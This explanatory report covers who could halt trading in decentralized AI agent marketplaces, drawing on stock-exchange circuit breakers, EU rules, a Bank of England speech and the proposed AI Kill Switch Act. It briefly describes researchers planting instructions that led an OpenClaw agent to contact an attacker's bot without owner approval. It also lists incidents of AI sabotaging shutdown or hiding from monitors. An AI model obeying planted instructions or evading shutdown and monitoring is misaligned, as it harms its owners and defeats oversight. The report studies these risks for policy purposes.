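# Authority to halt trading in decentralized AI agent marketplaces

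## What a market-wide halt requires and why agent marketplaces have no one to order it

A trading halt is a temporary stop to buying and selling. All US stock exchanges can halt at the same moment because they share rules, price data and a regulator. AI agents now do some of the buying and selling in other markets, across companies and countries that don't share these things. Who could halt trading there, and whether anyone should, are open questions in law, economics and AI safety.

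An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to plan and take actions, such as purchases, with little human involvement. The model is usually a large language model (LLM), which is trained on large amounts of text to generate text, and other software connects it to tools such as a web browser or a payment account. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan et al., 2026), a Gradient Institute report prepared for the Australian government, treats a loop as the defining feature of an agent: it plans a step, acts, observes the outcome and repeats. The loop matters for halts because an agent that finds one seller closed can look for another.

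An agent marketplace is any setting where AI agents trade goods, services or assets with one another, whether one company runs it or none does. A venue is any place where trades happen. A market-wide halt stops trading in an item at every venue, while a partial halt leaves some venues open. A circuit breaker is a halt that starts automatically when a measure crosses a set threshold, such as a price falling by a tenth within five minutes. Halt authority is the recognised power to order a halt, or the person or body that holds it.

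Stopping a market involves four jobs. A person or rule has to identify an event that justifies a halt and trigger it. The venues have to coordinate so that they stop together. The halt has to be enforced so that orders actually stop. Reopening then takes a judgment that the danger has passed and a price at which to restart trading. Outside the stock market, the ability to do these jobs can be split among different parties. For example, a payment company may be able to block purchases without seeing prices, while a researcher watching a public ledger may see a crash begin but have no power to stop it.

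*Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) proposes circuit breakers for agent markets. They trip when, for example, agents suddenly transact with one another more often or one group of agents takes over a resource. The response escalates from higher transaction costs or slower access for particular agents to a pause on all non-essential agent activity. Full operation resumes once someone has classified the anomaly and, if necessary, contained it. The design is useful on triggering and reopening, but coordination and enforcement look easy in it only because the breakers sit inside an "economic sandbox", a market whose designers can build in such controls from the start.

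The Google DeepMind paper *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) argues that the present path leads to a large, unplanned agent economy with few barriers between it and the human one, so a crash among agents could cause widespread financial harm outside it.

### Why anyone would stop agents from trading

According to *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025), when agents buy on people's behalf and sometimes buy the wrong thing, prices in a large market stay sound if each buyer is small and the mistakes are independent and average out to zero. When many firms run the same agent, its mistakes happen together instead of independently, so they don't cancel out.

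If *n* agents each misjudge a price, with errors of variance σ² and a correlation of ρ between any two of them, the variance of their average error is σ²/*n* + ρσ²(*n* − 1)/*n*. When ρ is zero, this variance approaches zero as *n* grows, but when ρ is 0.5, it stays above σ²/2 however many agents there are.

The other worry, raised by Tomašev and colleagues, is that AI systems can make thousands of decisions in an instant, too fast for a person to supervise, so any guardrail has to be in place beforehand. The usual precedent is the Flash Crash of 2010, when US shares briefly lost roughly $1 trillion in value. Hadfield and Koh think automated trading probably made it worse. The trading programs of 2010 were much simpler than today's agents, so the crash is evidence about fast feedback between machines but not much evidence about LLMs.

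In *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, Wang and Saxena (2026) gave three LLMs a stock position and one fake headline, and all three sold the whole position. They did the same when shown a real hoax, the false press release that cost Emulex $2.2 billion in 16 minutes in 2000. Wang and Saxena then simulated a market with agents that made decisions as these models had. With 400 agents, one fake headline crashed the price in every run, because each agent sold its whole position in a single order and all the orders arrived within one decision cycle. A crash could also deepen without an attacker. When the market held 400 agents that sell as prices fall, a drop of 9.2%, the size of the 2010 crash, became one of 17.3%. Limit Up-Limit Down, the rule that pauses trading in a single US stock when its price moves too far, did not trigger in any of the 300 headline runs.

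The simulation is a harsh test because its agents all sell everything at once, while real agents hold different positions and run on different schedules. The simulation also supports a remedy smaller than a market-wide halt, since both effects disappeared when Wang and Saxena added fixed loss limits outside the model and a switch that freezes an agent's orders without waiting for the model. However, none of the 15 academic trading designs they reviewed describes such a switch, and no venue can be sure that the agents it deals with have one.

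The same thing could happen outside finance. Reid and colleagues imagine a market such as energy retail, with a few sellers and a great many shopping agents. One seller cuts its price slightly and a large number of agents switch to it. The seller raises its price to manage the demand, the agents all move to whichever seller is now cheapest, and that seller raises its price in turn. This cycle can occur even when every agent is working as intended. Reid and colleagues suggest mandatory delays between decision and purchase, and circuit breakers that monitor switching across all agents.

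### Where agents trade in late 2026

Agent trade is still small, and much of it is between an agent and a human. Reid and colleagues consulted online marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and startups in mid-2026 and found that organisations rarely deliberately connect agents to one another. But agents already trade in five kinds of setting.

Company platforms are the most familiar kind of agent marketplace. In August 2026, Reid and colleagues described retailers on Amazon's marketplace whose pricing agents, under Amazon's rules, change prices many times a day in response to competitors' live prices. Agents also trade through stockbrokers, and Wang and Saxena cite a count by Robinhood, a US broker, of more than 150,000 agentic trading accounts by September 2026. Stock-market halts already cover shares that those accounts trade, so the accounts are a poor guide to the harder cases.

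Card networks have adapted their systems so that agents can pay. In June 2026 Mastercard launched a service that lets AI agents transact with each other, according to PYMNTS's *Mastercard Enables AI Agents to Pay Each Other* (2026). By November it had finished a pilot in Singapore in which an agent bought digital services for a business. The business sets the permitted purchases and a spending limit, and the system applies them at the point of payment, as The Paypers' *Mastercard, Antom test AI agent payments* describes. Volumes are low, and on the third-quarter earnings call chief executive Michael Miebach spoke of "early days" and said the numbers were not yet significant overall, according to The Paypers' *Mastercard and OpenAI sign agentic commerce partnership*. Visa announced on 18 November that more than 140 participants had joined the latest phase of its own programme, but that is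 the number of companies getting ready, not the number of purchases.

Open protocols let agents from different makers deal with each other without a common platform. Agent2Agent standardizes messages between agents, and the Model Context Protocol standardizes how agents connect to tools and data. Agents can also act openly on the web. For example, users of OpenClaw, an open-source agent that appeared in January 2026, have had it check in to flights and work through customer-service systems. Reid and colleagues note that it did so without a pre-existing list of acceptable counterparties.

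Blockchain markets run on a ledger that many computers maintain together. On some of them, a smart contract, a program that executes transactions according to rules in its code, replaces the company that would otherwise match and settle trades. Payment is often in a stablecoin, a digital token meant to hold a fixed value, usually one US dollar. The best-measured case is x402, a protocol for small purchases of data and computing. An agent requests a paid resource, receives the price, and signs a payment. An intermediary called a facilitator then submits the payment to the blockchain and pays the network's fee.

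Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, counted 136.7 million x402 payments on the Base blockchain between 17 September 2025 and 23 June 2026, worth $44.1 million in total, or about 32 cents each. Most were not trade in any useful sense, since 21% returned money to the payer or moved it round a closed loop, and another 64% moved it between linked accounts. Ling and colleagues leave open the possibility that some of the linked accounts are a platform's ordinary internal bookkeeping. They could trace only $187,861 to services they could name, and they put the upper bound on independent trade at $20.3 million. A circuit breaker based on the number of payments in such a market would mostly measure operators' payments to themselves.

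The system is also less dispersed than the word "blockchain" suggests. *When HTTP 402 Meets the Blockchain* (2026) covers the Base and Solana blockchains from October to December 2025 and attributes 77 million transactions to one facilitator, the US cryptocurrency company Coinbase, far more than to any other.

Direct deals need no venue operator. Agents from the company Pactum negotiate with Walmart's suppliers within limits that Walmart sets, and Reid and colleagues describe this as in large-scale use in August 2026. A person still negotiates for the supplier, so direct deals with an agent on both sides are the least established of the five settings, though Reid and colleagues regard them as a near-term extension of a working system.

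### Three tiers of governance

Reid and colleagues sort all such settings by one test: what is the least governance that binds any two agents that interact?

Under singular governance, one organisation deploys every agent and can change or stop any of them. Under federated governance, several organisations bring their own agents into a shared environment and accept common rules, set by the members or by a mediator such as a marketplace. Reid and colleagues compare this to a flight from Sydney to Singapore, which is routine even though it involves two national regulators, because both work within an international framework. Open environments have no such framework. An agent there has to treat whoever it meets as possibly hostile, and the only rules are those that some participants have adopted voluntarily.

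An agent's tier depends on what its organisation lets it do, regardless of its technical ability. An agent can also change tiers in the middle of a task. Security researchers at Zenity Labs planted instructions that led an OpenClaw agent, without its owner's approval, to open a new chat channel to a bot the researchers controlled. At that point, a halt that depends on a platform's rules can no longer stop the agent.

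Reid and colleagues list the "absence of convening authority" in open environments as a risk factor, meaning a condition that makes failures more likely without being a failure itself. Nobody has the standing to issue identities to all agents, enforce a shutdown across everyone's deployments or set rules for the whole population. Any existing rules apply only to the agents of those who signed up to them.

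Reid and colleagues observe that the components of a market-wide halt are well understood, with stock-market circuit breakers as the model, but that no single operator can stop a cascade that runs through registries, identity providers and marketplaces at once. The operators have no forum for acting together, and it is unclear what legal protection an operator would have for ordering a halt that interrupted other people's business.

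This is a gap in institutions, and institutions can change. Hadfield and Koh note that AI agents lack registration and identity systems, and that states invented the equivalent systems for people, introducing legal surnames and citizen rolls as trade and cities grew. Reid and colleagues make no policy recommendations, and their account is compatible with a public authority, an agreement among companies, or no change.

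### Four venues and one faulty price feed

In a hypothetical market, agents trade in four places, buying and selling hours of time on rented cloud computers at a normal price of $2 an hour.

| Venue | Share of trading | What it is | Who could stop trade there |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | A US company's platform | The company |
| B | 30% | A European platform where buyers pay by card | The company, or the card network by refusing payments |
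| C | 20% | A smart-contract market that settles in stablecoins | Nobody, unless the program includes a way to pause it |
| D | 10% | Direct deals between pairs of agents | The two parties to each deal |

One afternoon a widely used price feed misplaces a decimal point and reports $0.20. Many of the agents run on the same AI model, and within seconds of reading the feed they offer their hours for sale. The real price drops to $1.40. Other agents, which never used the feed, react to the drop by selling too. Correcting the feed no longer ends the selling, because the low price is real.

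By Reid and colleagues' test, A and B are each federated, since the company sets terms for everyone who trades there. The market as a whole is open because no rule binds both an agent on A and an agent on C, even though each moves the price the other sees.

A is the most natural platform to trigger a halt because it sees the most trade. But A's staff see only a rush of sell orders on their own platform, which real news could also cause. The feed's operator could tell them the cause if it had noticed the fault. Anyone can read C's trades on the public ledger, but B's figures are proprietary and nobody sees D's. A's staff also can't check whether the sellers share a model. Reid and colleagues expect reliance on common models to be impossible to observe in open environments.

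Suppose that A stops anyway. B can then halt on a competitor's word or stay open and collect fees from A's displaced customers. If B's halt costs its customers money, it has no rule to cite in its defence. If B stays open, 60% of the market is still trading. If both halt, 30% is still trading, and there may be nobody to contact about halting that part.

Enforcement is firm on A and B, where the companies can refuse orders and the card network can refuse payments, but weak elsewhere. The agents belong to A's customers and keep planning and acting, so they move on to C or to direct deals. *The Law of Stop* (2026) identifies six separate points where someone could interrupt an agentic system, from the model to the power supply, and finds that a halt at any one of them leaves the system as a whole running. The model's developer could cut off access for every agent that depends on its servers.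 That would also stop agents doing unrelated work, and if people can download the model, copies they run themselves would keep working.

A can resume trading whenever it likes, but if it reopens at $2 while hours sell for 90 cents on C, agents will buy on C and sell on A until A's price collapses again. To prevent this, the venues need a common view of the right price, or at least an agreed order in which to resume, and no one is in a position to provide either. Trades already made at the faulty price are also hard to reverse. Once an agent has committed its owner to a deal with another organisation, as Reid and colleagues stress, the owner cannot undo it alone and has to rely on cooperation, contract or the courts, all of which move at human speed. A's terms of service may let the company cancel such trades, but on C the payments have settled and some of the buyers will already have used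 the hours.

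## How stock exchanges halt trading together

Shares in a large US company trade on many venues. Seventeen stock exchanges belong to the plan that limits price swings in single stocks, according to the *Order Granting Approval of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026) from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US stock-market regulator. Brokers also run their own venues, and the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), an industry body that supervises US brokers, oversees trading there. Anyone who buys a share on one venue can sell it on another a moment later.

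Three groups, Cboe, Nasdaq and NYSE (the New York Stock Exchange), own 12 of the 17 exchanges, so ownership is more concentrated than the number of exchanges suggests. But the groups compete for the same orders, and each could gain by staying open while a rival stopped. They stop together because their rules require it.

### The market-wide circuit breaker

The broadest automatic halt depends on the S&P 500, an index of the share prices of about 500 large US companies. If the index falls 7% from the previous day's close (Level 1) or 13% (Level 2), trading in all stocks stops for 15 minutes. If it falls 20% (Level 3), the market closes for the rest of the day. This is NYSE Rule 7.12, and the other stock exchanges have matching rules.

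Levels 1 and 2 apply only between 9:30 a.m. and 3:25 p.m. Eastern Time, and each can stop the market only once a day. If a 7% fall in the index halts trading, and the index then stays 8% down all afternoon after the market reopens, trading continues unless the fall reaches 13%. Rises in the index do not trigger a halt, however large they are.

Trading halts automatically when the index falls to one of the trigger levels. These levels are public before the market opens, and anyone with a price feed can see how close the index is to them. This makes the circuit breaker predictable and hard to abuse, but it responds only to a fall in prices, whatever the cause. Exchange staff who noticed a dangerous fault while prices were still normal would need a different power to halt trading.

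### Price bands for single stocks

The Limit Up-Limit Down Plan covers stocks one at a time. Its predecessor, in force in 2010 and 2011, halted a stock for five minutes after its price had moved 10% within five minutes. Moise (2023) writes that this rule halted large stocks too often, sometimes because of a mistaken trade, and that the auctions held when stocks reopened were poor. A single typing error could halt a stock because the rule acted only after a trade had happened.

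The plan that replaced it from 2013 blocks trades too far from the stock's average price over the last few minutes. For a large stock priced above $3, the limit is 5% in either direction for most of the day, according to an NYSE fact sheet (2015). A stock that has averaged $100 can therefore trade only between $95 and $105. If the market stays at either limit for 15 seconds, the exchange that lists the stock must pause trading in it on every venue.

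The 15 seconds help separate a mistake from a real change in value. After a mistake, other traders buy the cheap shares and the price moves back inside the band. If nobody buys them at $95, the price probably needs to change, and the pause gives buyers time to arrive.

The exchanges and the SEC's economists both studied the plan and found that it reduced volatility, according to Nasdaq's *Twenty-Seventh Amendment of the Plan to Address Extraordinary Market Volatility* (2026). The SEC made the plan permanent in 2019, although trading had reopened badly after pauses in August 2015.

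### The listing exchange

Every US-listed stock has a home exchange, usually the one where the company chose to list. Other exchanges may trade the stock too, but the home exchange checks that the company still meets its listing standards, receives important news from the company, and decides when to halt trading in the stock.

The SEC's *Notice of Filing and Immediate Effectiveness of Proposed Rule Change* (2025) contains NYSE's latest version of these rules. A Regulatory Halt stops trading in a stock on every venue, while an Operational Halt stops it on one exchange and lets the others continue. Exchanges use partial halts only when the reason for stopping does not apply to the whole market.

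A listing exchange must call a Regulatory Halt when a price band or the market-wide breaker requires one. It may also choose to call one, for example after a regional disaster, a failure of the shared price data, or a malfunction that produces a run of trades at prices unrelated to the real market. If cloud-computer hours were a listed stock, the misplaced decimal point would nearly fit that last description, and staff could halt trading before prices fell.

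For these discretionary halts, staff must judge in good faith how severe the problem is, how long it will last and whom it will affect. They consult the other venues if feasible but don't need their consent.

A Regulatory Halt starts when the listing exchange declares it, even if other venues receive the message late. Some trades may execute on those venues in the meantime. Because all the exchanges use the same start time, they can decide afterwards which of those trades to cancel. An exchange can backdate a halt only in exigent circumstances. In one earlier case, a listing exchange lifted a halt by mistake, so it dated the new halt from the moment of the error.

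Exchanges have been slow to agree on common wording, even when they share a regulator. They proposed common halt provisions in February 2021, the SEC approved them that May, and NYSE filed its matching rule in June 2025. According to PolicyRisk's *NYSE American Refreshes Trading Halt Lists for Clarity* (2026), NYSE American's version was still not in operation in March 2026 because the exchanges plan to switch over together. Until they do, the older duty to honour a Regulatory Halt applies.

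### The shared data feed and the duty to obey

Two securities information processors (SIPs) collect quotes and trades from every exchange and publish them as a combined feed. The SIP Operating Committees' *SIPs Submit Plan Amendment to Extend Operating Hours to Accommodate Overnight Trading* (2025) dates this arrangement to the late 1970s, when the SEC ordered exchanges to send in their prices. One processor handles Nasdaq-listed stocks under the UTP Plan, and the other handles the rest under the CTA Plan. Both plans are SEC-approved agreements among the exchanges.

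The same feed carries halt notices. The listing exchange notifies the processor, which sends a message to other exchanges' computers, and those computers stop matching orders. Many venues rely on this message alone. If the processor can't send it, the listing exchange has to use slower channels, such as its website or its own data feed. Exchanges must monitor the agreed channels throughout the trading day, but a halt isn't delayed if an exchange fails to do so.

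All the exchanges and FINRA have rules that require them to honour a Regulatory Halt. The price-band plan also covers broker-run trading venues, which must each have written procedures for complying. FINRA's Rule 5260 also forbids brokers to trade a halted stock off the exchanges. A broker that broke this rule would risk a fine, a suspension or expulsion from FINRA, and expulsion would end most brokers' business. During a halt, therefore, no US broker may lawfully handle an investor's order to sell.

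### The SEC's emergency powers

Section 12(k) of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 lets the SEC suspend trading without relying on any exchange. The SEC can suspend trading in a single stock for up to ten business days, or all stock trading, on exchanges and elsewhere, for up to 90 calendar days. The market-wide suspension requires the President to confirm that he or she does not disapprove.

The SEC can also suspend or change market rules by order in an emergency, such as sudden price swings that threaten orderly markets. An order can last up to ten business days, or up to 30 calendar days in total if the SEC extends it.

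The SEC uses the single-stock power regularly. In March 2020, it suspended trading in a little-known company, Zoom Technologies, partly because investors seemed to be confusing it with the video-call company Zoom. In September 2008, it used the emergency power to ban short selling, a way of betting that a price will fall, in about 800 financial companies. People have to draft and approve each order, so section 12(k) is too slow for a crash that lasts minutes. It is more useful for problems that last days or that the automatic rules don't cover.

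The four jobs in a halt therefore fall to different parties:

| Job | Who does it | Main rules |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A data processor watches the S&P 500; the listing exchange decides for single stocks | NYSE Rules 7.11, 7.12 and 7.18, and other exchanges' equivalents |
| Coordination | The two data processors pass the halt message to every venue | CTA Plan and UTP Plan |
| Enforcement | Exchanges block orders, FINRA disciplines brokers, and the SEC supervises both | Exchange rules, FINRA Rule 5260, Exchange Act sections 12(k) and 19 |
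| Reopening | The listing exchange runs an auction and the other venues wait for it | NYSE Rules 7.12, 7.18 and 7.35, and other exchanges' equivalents |

### The halt of 18 March 2020

The market-wide circuit breaker stopped US trading on 9, 12, 16 and 18 March 2020, as the Covid-19 pandemic spread. The fullest account is the *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), which exchange and FINRA representatives wrote at the SEC's request, with advisers from large trading firms. The 18 March halt is the easiest to follow because it came in the middle of the day, when all stocks were already trading.

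At 7:00 a.m. and again at 8:00 a.m. Eastern Time, the CTA processor calculated the three trigger levels from the previous day's close and sent them out. From 9:30 a.m. it received an updated S&P 500 value every second. The market rose at first, then began to drop around 10:45. As the index fell toward Level 1, NYSE opened a conference call and emailed staff at the other exchanges, the regulators and the clearing houses, which settle trades. The call stayed open until every stock had reopened.

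At 12:56:17 p.m. the index crossed the 7% threshold. The processor announced the breach, and the listing exchanges sent a halt message for each of their stocks. More than 9,000 stocks and funds stopped trading. About 900,000 series of options (contracts to buy or sell shares at a set price) also stopped, because the options exchanges' rules require options trading to halt when stock trading does.

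During the halt, most of Cboe's stock exchanges accepted new orders and cancellations but held the orders in a queue. At 1:11:17 p.m., 15 minutes after the breach, the listing exchanges began their reopening auctions. An auction collects buy and sell orders and matches them at one price, so trading doesn't restart with whichever order arrives first. All S&P 500 stocks reopened within another 15 minutes. The index fell further, then recovered, and closed 5.2% down.

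The halt was slower at CME, the Chicago exchange for S&P 500 futures. A future is a contract to trade at a set price on a later date, and its price moves with the shares. CME doesn't receive the stock-market feed, so its staff heard about the halt on the conference call and stopped trading by hand about a minute after each breach. The Working Group counted about 4,400 contracts traded at CME in the gap, and none of those trades were cancelled. Options exchanges cancelled about 5,000 trades that came in after the four halts. A phone call can evidently replace a shared feed if the right people are already on the line, but the halt comes about a minute later.

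The Working Group concluded that the four halts calmed the market without causing harm. After each reopening, second-to-second price swings settled to about the level of other turbulent days that spring. But the group could not observe the same days without a halt, and its members ran the system they were assessing. On 9, 12 and 16 March, the index closed below the level that had triggered the halt, by as much as five percentage points on 16 March. That doesn't mean the halts failed, since a halt doesn't remove the bad news that is driving prices down. The evidence that the exchanges stopped and restarted together is much stronger than the evidence that stopping helped.

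The exchanges managed this partly because they had prepared. The data processors test the breaker four times a year, and each exchange must take part in at least two tests. While preparing for a test in June 2019, staff found that the listing exchanges had different plans for the morning after a Level 3 halt, and that one processor would have rejected some closing prices on the day of the halt. The exchanges fixed both problems in March 2020, the month the breaker tripped four times. The market has not needed a Level 3 halt so far, but without the tests, the exchanges would probably have first discovered these problems during a crash.

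### The Brady report and the agency that Congress never created

In the US, the SEC oversees stocks and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) oversees stock futures. A government report called for closer coordination between the two agencies 32 years before the 2020 halts.

On 19 October 1987 the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large companies, fell 22.6%. President Reagan appointed a task force under the investment banker Nicholas Brady, which reported in January 1988. The Brady report concluded that the markets for stocks, options and stock futures were in practice one market, and that treating them as separate had made the crash worse. It recommended that one agency coordinate the few rules that affect all of them, and it considered the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, well qualified for the role. It also recommended coordinated trading halts.

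Congress never gave any agency that role. The exchanges adopted market-wide halts anyway in 1988, with the approval of the two existing regulators. Before 2020 the breaker tripped only once, on 27 October 1997, according to Law360's *March Trading Halts May Complicate Securities Class Actions* (2020). The exchanges later set the triggers so wide that the breaker did not trip in the Flash Crash of 2010. In 2012 they lowered the triggers to today's levels and switched from the Dow to the S&P 500. IEX's *Price Discovery During Market Wide Circuit Breakers Part 1* (2020) describes the S&P 500 as a better basis for coordinating halts between shares and futures.

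This history is evidence that a market-wide halt doesn't need a single authority over the whole market. Two regulators and many competing exchanges coordinated halts through matching rules and a conference call. But they had advantages that agent marketplaces lack. Both regulators belonged to one government, and every exchange already needed a regulator's approval to operate.

Exchanges also had to fix their coordination repeatedly. Before three of the four halts in March 2020, stock futures had already fallen 5%, their overnight limit, and could trade no lower, while the circuit breaker for shares was set at 7%. In October 2020 CME raised its limit to 7% to match. It also began to reopen futures five minutes before shares after a Level 1 or Level 2 halt, so that traders could use the futures price to help value the shares.

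### The European approach

The European Union has no equivalent of the S&P 500 circuit breaker. Article 48(5) of MiFID II, its main directive on trading venues, requires each exchange to be able to halt or constrain trading when a price moves sharply within a short time. Each exchange sets its own thresholds based on how actively people trade the instrument and reports them to its national regulator.

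If an exchange that matters for trading in a particular share halts it, that exchange must notify the authorities, who decide whether to halt the share on other venues until the first exchange reopens. Suppose a French company's main market is in Paris and its shares also trade on a Dutch platform. Unlike a Regulatory Halt in the US, a halt in Paris doesn't automatically stop trading on the other platform. Officials would discuss whether to extend the halt, and if they decided to, the Dutch authority would have to order it on the Dutch platform.

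Having officials confer before a joint halt leaves more room for local judgment. An exchange whose own prices look normal can stay open, and no single exchange can close the others. The weakness is the delay, which matters most in a fast crash.

The 2024 review of MiFID II kept this structure. It required exchanges to be able to halt trading in emergencies as well, and to publish information about the circumstances that lead to halts and the principles behind their settings. If an exchange fails to halt disorderly trading, national authorities can now take measures to restore order, but each authority still acts only on its own venues.

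### Overnight and tokenised trading in 2026

Longer trading hours are testing the limits of the US market's halt system. Five exchanges planned to start trading between 9 p.m. and 4 a.m. from 6 December 2026, with conditional SEC approval, according to *Why 23-Hour Trading Won't Upend Securities Event Studies* (Walia, 2026).

The market-wide breaker doesn't operate overnight, because it tracks the S&P 500 only from 9:30 a.m. In August 2026, the SEC approved temporary price bands to use instead. The lower limit is 20% below the smaller of a stock's closing price and its last price at 7:45 p.m., and the upper limit is 20% above the larger. A stock that closes at $100 and is at $96 at 7:45 p.m. could trade overnight between $76.80 and $120. For stocks priced at $1 or more, each limit must also be at least $3 from the price it is based on, which makes the limits very loose for low-priced stocks.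 A $5 stock could fall 60% without passing its limit.

Trading doesn't pause when a stock reaches a price limit overnight. The listing exchange may call a Regulatory Halt if the limits are interfering with fair pricing, and the stock then stays closed until at least 4 a.m. In Nasdaq's filing, the exchanges acknowledge that the price bands may slow price changes somewhat, but consider this acceptable in exchange for protection against errors when few people are trading. They plan to replace the bands once they have data from the new session.

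The other change is tokenised shares, which are records of share ownership on a blockchain. *NYSE Rule Change Enabling Trading of Tokenized Securities* (Free Writings & Perspectives, 2026) explains that on NYSE, the buyer's broker asks for a token when it places the order. The Depository Trust Company, which holds most US shares on behalf of brokers, creates the token only after the trade settles. The trade happens on the exchange like any other, so a halt stops it in the same way.

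On 17 September 2026 the SEC created a five-year exemption for Tokenized Securities Venues, where people trade tokenised shares on a blockchain through smart contracts. Each contract holds a pool of two assets, such as a company's shares and a stablecoin, and sets the price from the ratio between them. National Law Review's *The SEC's Innovation Exemption* explains that such a venue doesn't have to register as an exchange and isn't a "trading center" under the SEC's main market rules.

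That detail matters because the definition of a Regulatory Halt covers trading at all "Trading Centers", and the price-band plan binds the same group. The usual rules would therefore not extend a listing exchange's halt to one of these venues. Any duty to stop trading would have to come from the conditions of the exemption, which include publishing the venue's own halt procedures. The SEC's power under section 12(k) to suspend trading in a stock should still apply, because it attaches to the security and not to the type of venue, but the SEC has to issue an order to use it.

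These venues are the closest thing in the stock market to venue C, the smart-contract market in the cloud-computer example. The SEC has added a US operator that it can identify and participants whose identities the operator has checked, both of which venue C lacks.

### Five conditions that a stock-market halt depends on

A trading halt must specify what can't be traded, which is straightforward for listed securities. A company's ordinary shares are the same on every exchange, and options on them are tied to the same stock, so one halt can cover all of them. In an agent marketplace, one hour of rented computing may differ from another in chip speed or contract terms. An order to stop trading "the same item" would lead to disputes about what counts as the same, and agents could switch to a close substitute.

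Each stock also has a home exchange, which can halt trading on all exchanges and set the price at which trading restarts. If a stock is listed on two exchanges, the one that has listed it longest has this role. Cloud-computer hours have no home exchange because nobody lists them. The largest platform could take the role, but its competitors would be giving a rival the power to halt their trading. Large stock exchanges can accept this more easily because each has the same power over the stocks it lists.

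Licensed exchange members carry out halt orders. Mondaq's *NYSE And Nasdaq Move To 23-Hour Trading Day* (2026) notes that only member brokers may trade directly in the new overnight sessions, and everyone else has to go through one of them. A broker that trades during a halt can lose its licence. That penalty doesn't apply to an AI agent that pays from its own blockchain wallet, because the agent needs no licence.

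Shared data makes the halt fast, because every venue sees the same trigger and receives the same message. CME managed with a telephone instead, but it had an agreed rule, a known contact and staff on duty, and a minute's delay would matter more when agents are trading.

The fifth condition is a single legal order. Every duty in the US system rests on laws that one government can enforce against exchanges and brokers in its jurisdiction. The EU manages with a looser version, in which national authorities apply a common directive and consult each other. Venues A and B in the cloud-computer example have neither arrangement.

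## The case for a public authority that can halt agent trading

US stock exchanges halt trading together because one government can enforce the laws behind their rules. The most direct way to protect agent marketplaces would be to pass similar laws for them and empower a public authority, such as a regulator, ministry or central bank, to apply them. So far the idea exists only in a central banker's question, several bills in the US Congress, and a few powers that legislators in Europe and Asia wrote for other purposes.

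### What a statute can do that a contract can't

A contract binds only the parties that sign it. If platforms A and B in the cloud-computer example agreed to stop together, a new platform could open the next day and advertise that it never closes. A statute would apply to the new platform from its first trade. It would also apply to B whether or not B agreed with the halt, so A could stop without fear of losing its customers to B. A statute could also give venues clear legal protection when they obey a halt order, which they now lack.

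A public body can also weigh losses to outsiders. Suppose a 15-minute halt costs the four venues $1 million in lost business, of which A loses $400,000. Without a halt, the crash does $10 million of damage, but only $500,000 of that falls on the venues, including $200,000 on A. The rest falls on lenders and on businesses whose software stops because an agent sold the computing time it ran on. Even if all four venues were sure to stop together, A would give up $400,000 to save $200,000. The other venues would also lose twice what they saved, so none has a financial reason to halt, even though the crash costs ten times as much as the halt.

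More generally, let *H* be the harm that a halt prevents, *c* its cost to the venues and *s* the fraction of *H* that falls on them. If each venue bears the same share of the venues' harm as of the cost, the venues will halt only when *sH* > *c*, but a halt is worthwhile whenever *H* > *c*. As more of the harm falls on outsiders, *s* shrinks and venues more often stay open when they should halt.

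Lawmakers could instead make venues pay for the damage they cause by staying open. That would change A's calculation without giving anyone the power to halt trading. But a court would have to trace a particular loss to one venue's decision, which would be very hard after a crash that spread across four venues.

Public officials may be wrong about a halt as often as companies are, but they are easier to hold to account. A company that halts a market may profit from the halt, for example because it owns cloud computing hours and wants the price to stop falling. Its customers' main remedy is the contract that the company wrote. An official who orders a halt acts under a published law, and people who lose money can complain to courts and legislators, who can demand reasons.

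The SEC's section 12(k) power to suspend stock trading is too slow for a crash that lasts minutes, and an authority that had to approve each halt in an agent market would have the same problem. It would probably do better to make every venue adopt the same automatic trigger, test it regularly and punish venues that ignore it. Officials could keep a power to order halts themselves for emergencies that last days.

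### The Bank of England's question

Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, discussed autonomous AI in trading in *Agents of change*, a speech at the European Central Bank's annual forum in Sintra, Portugal, on 30 June 2026. She said trading firms still use it mostly for lower-risk work such as research, but that this could change quickly. She also said that many agents responding the same way to the same prompt could worsen price swings in a crisis, especially if their objectives have drifted from the original ones.

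Breeden listed possible remedies to study, including writing public policy aims into the agents' objectives and creating guardrails "analogous to circuit breakers or kill switches". These guardrails would limit or stop trading across the whole market if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. She asked whether markets need them but did not propose a design, a threshold or a procedure for reopening, or suggest who would order a halt. Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns* therefore makes the plan sound a little more advanced than it was.

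The Bank's practical work is at an earlier stage. It is experimenting with simulations alongside Germany's central bank and the innovation arm of the Bank for International Settlements, which is owned by central banks. They want to learn which features of an agent's design lead to herding, where many traders make the same move at once. Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026) reports that the Bank had already defended this approach in a letter to Parliament's Treasury Committee, which had accused it of waiting to see what happened.

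Running the simulations first is sensible because a halt needs a threshold, and the existing ones may not suit agents. In Wang and Saxena's simulated crashes, the rule that pauses trading in individual US stocks never triggered. But if a crash came during the research, the Bank would have no agent-specific halt ready.

Breeden also discussed agents that shop and pay for people. Her concerns there were how users give consent, who bears the loss when an agent makes a mistaken purchase, and whether companies will build payment systems that don't work together. She did not mention halts in that context. The speech is therefore evidence that a central bank takes market-wide halts seriously for financial trading, but it offers much less support for a power to halt trading in ordinary goods.

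### The AI Kill Switch Act

The most detailed US proposal is the *AI Kill Switch Act*, which Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced in the House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. The bill would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a company to restrict or shut down its AI system. The Secretary would first have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, and determine that a "covered incident" had occurred.

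Four kinds of event count as covered incidents:

- Sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut the system down, or interference with one.
- Conduct that the developer or operator did not intend and that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
- An AI system hiding its capabilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- Loss of control, where the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

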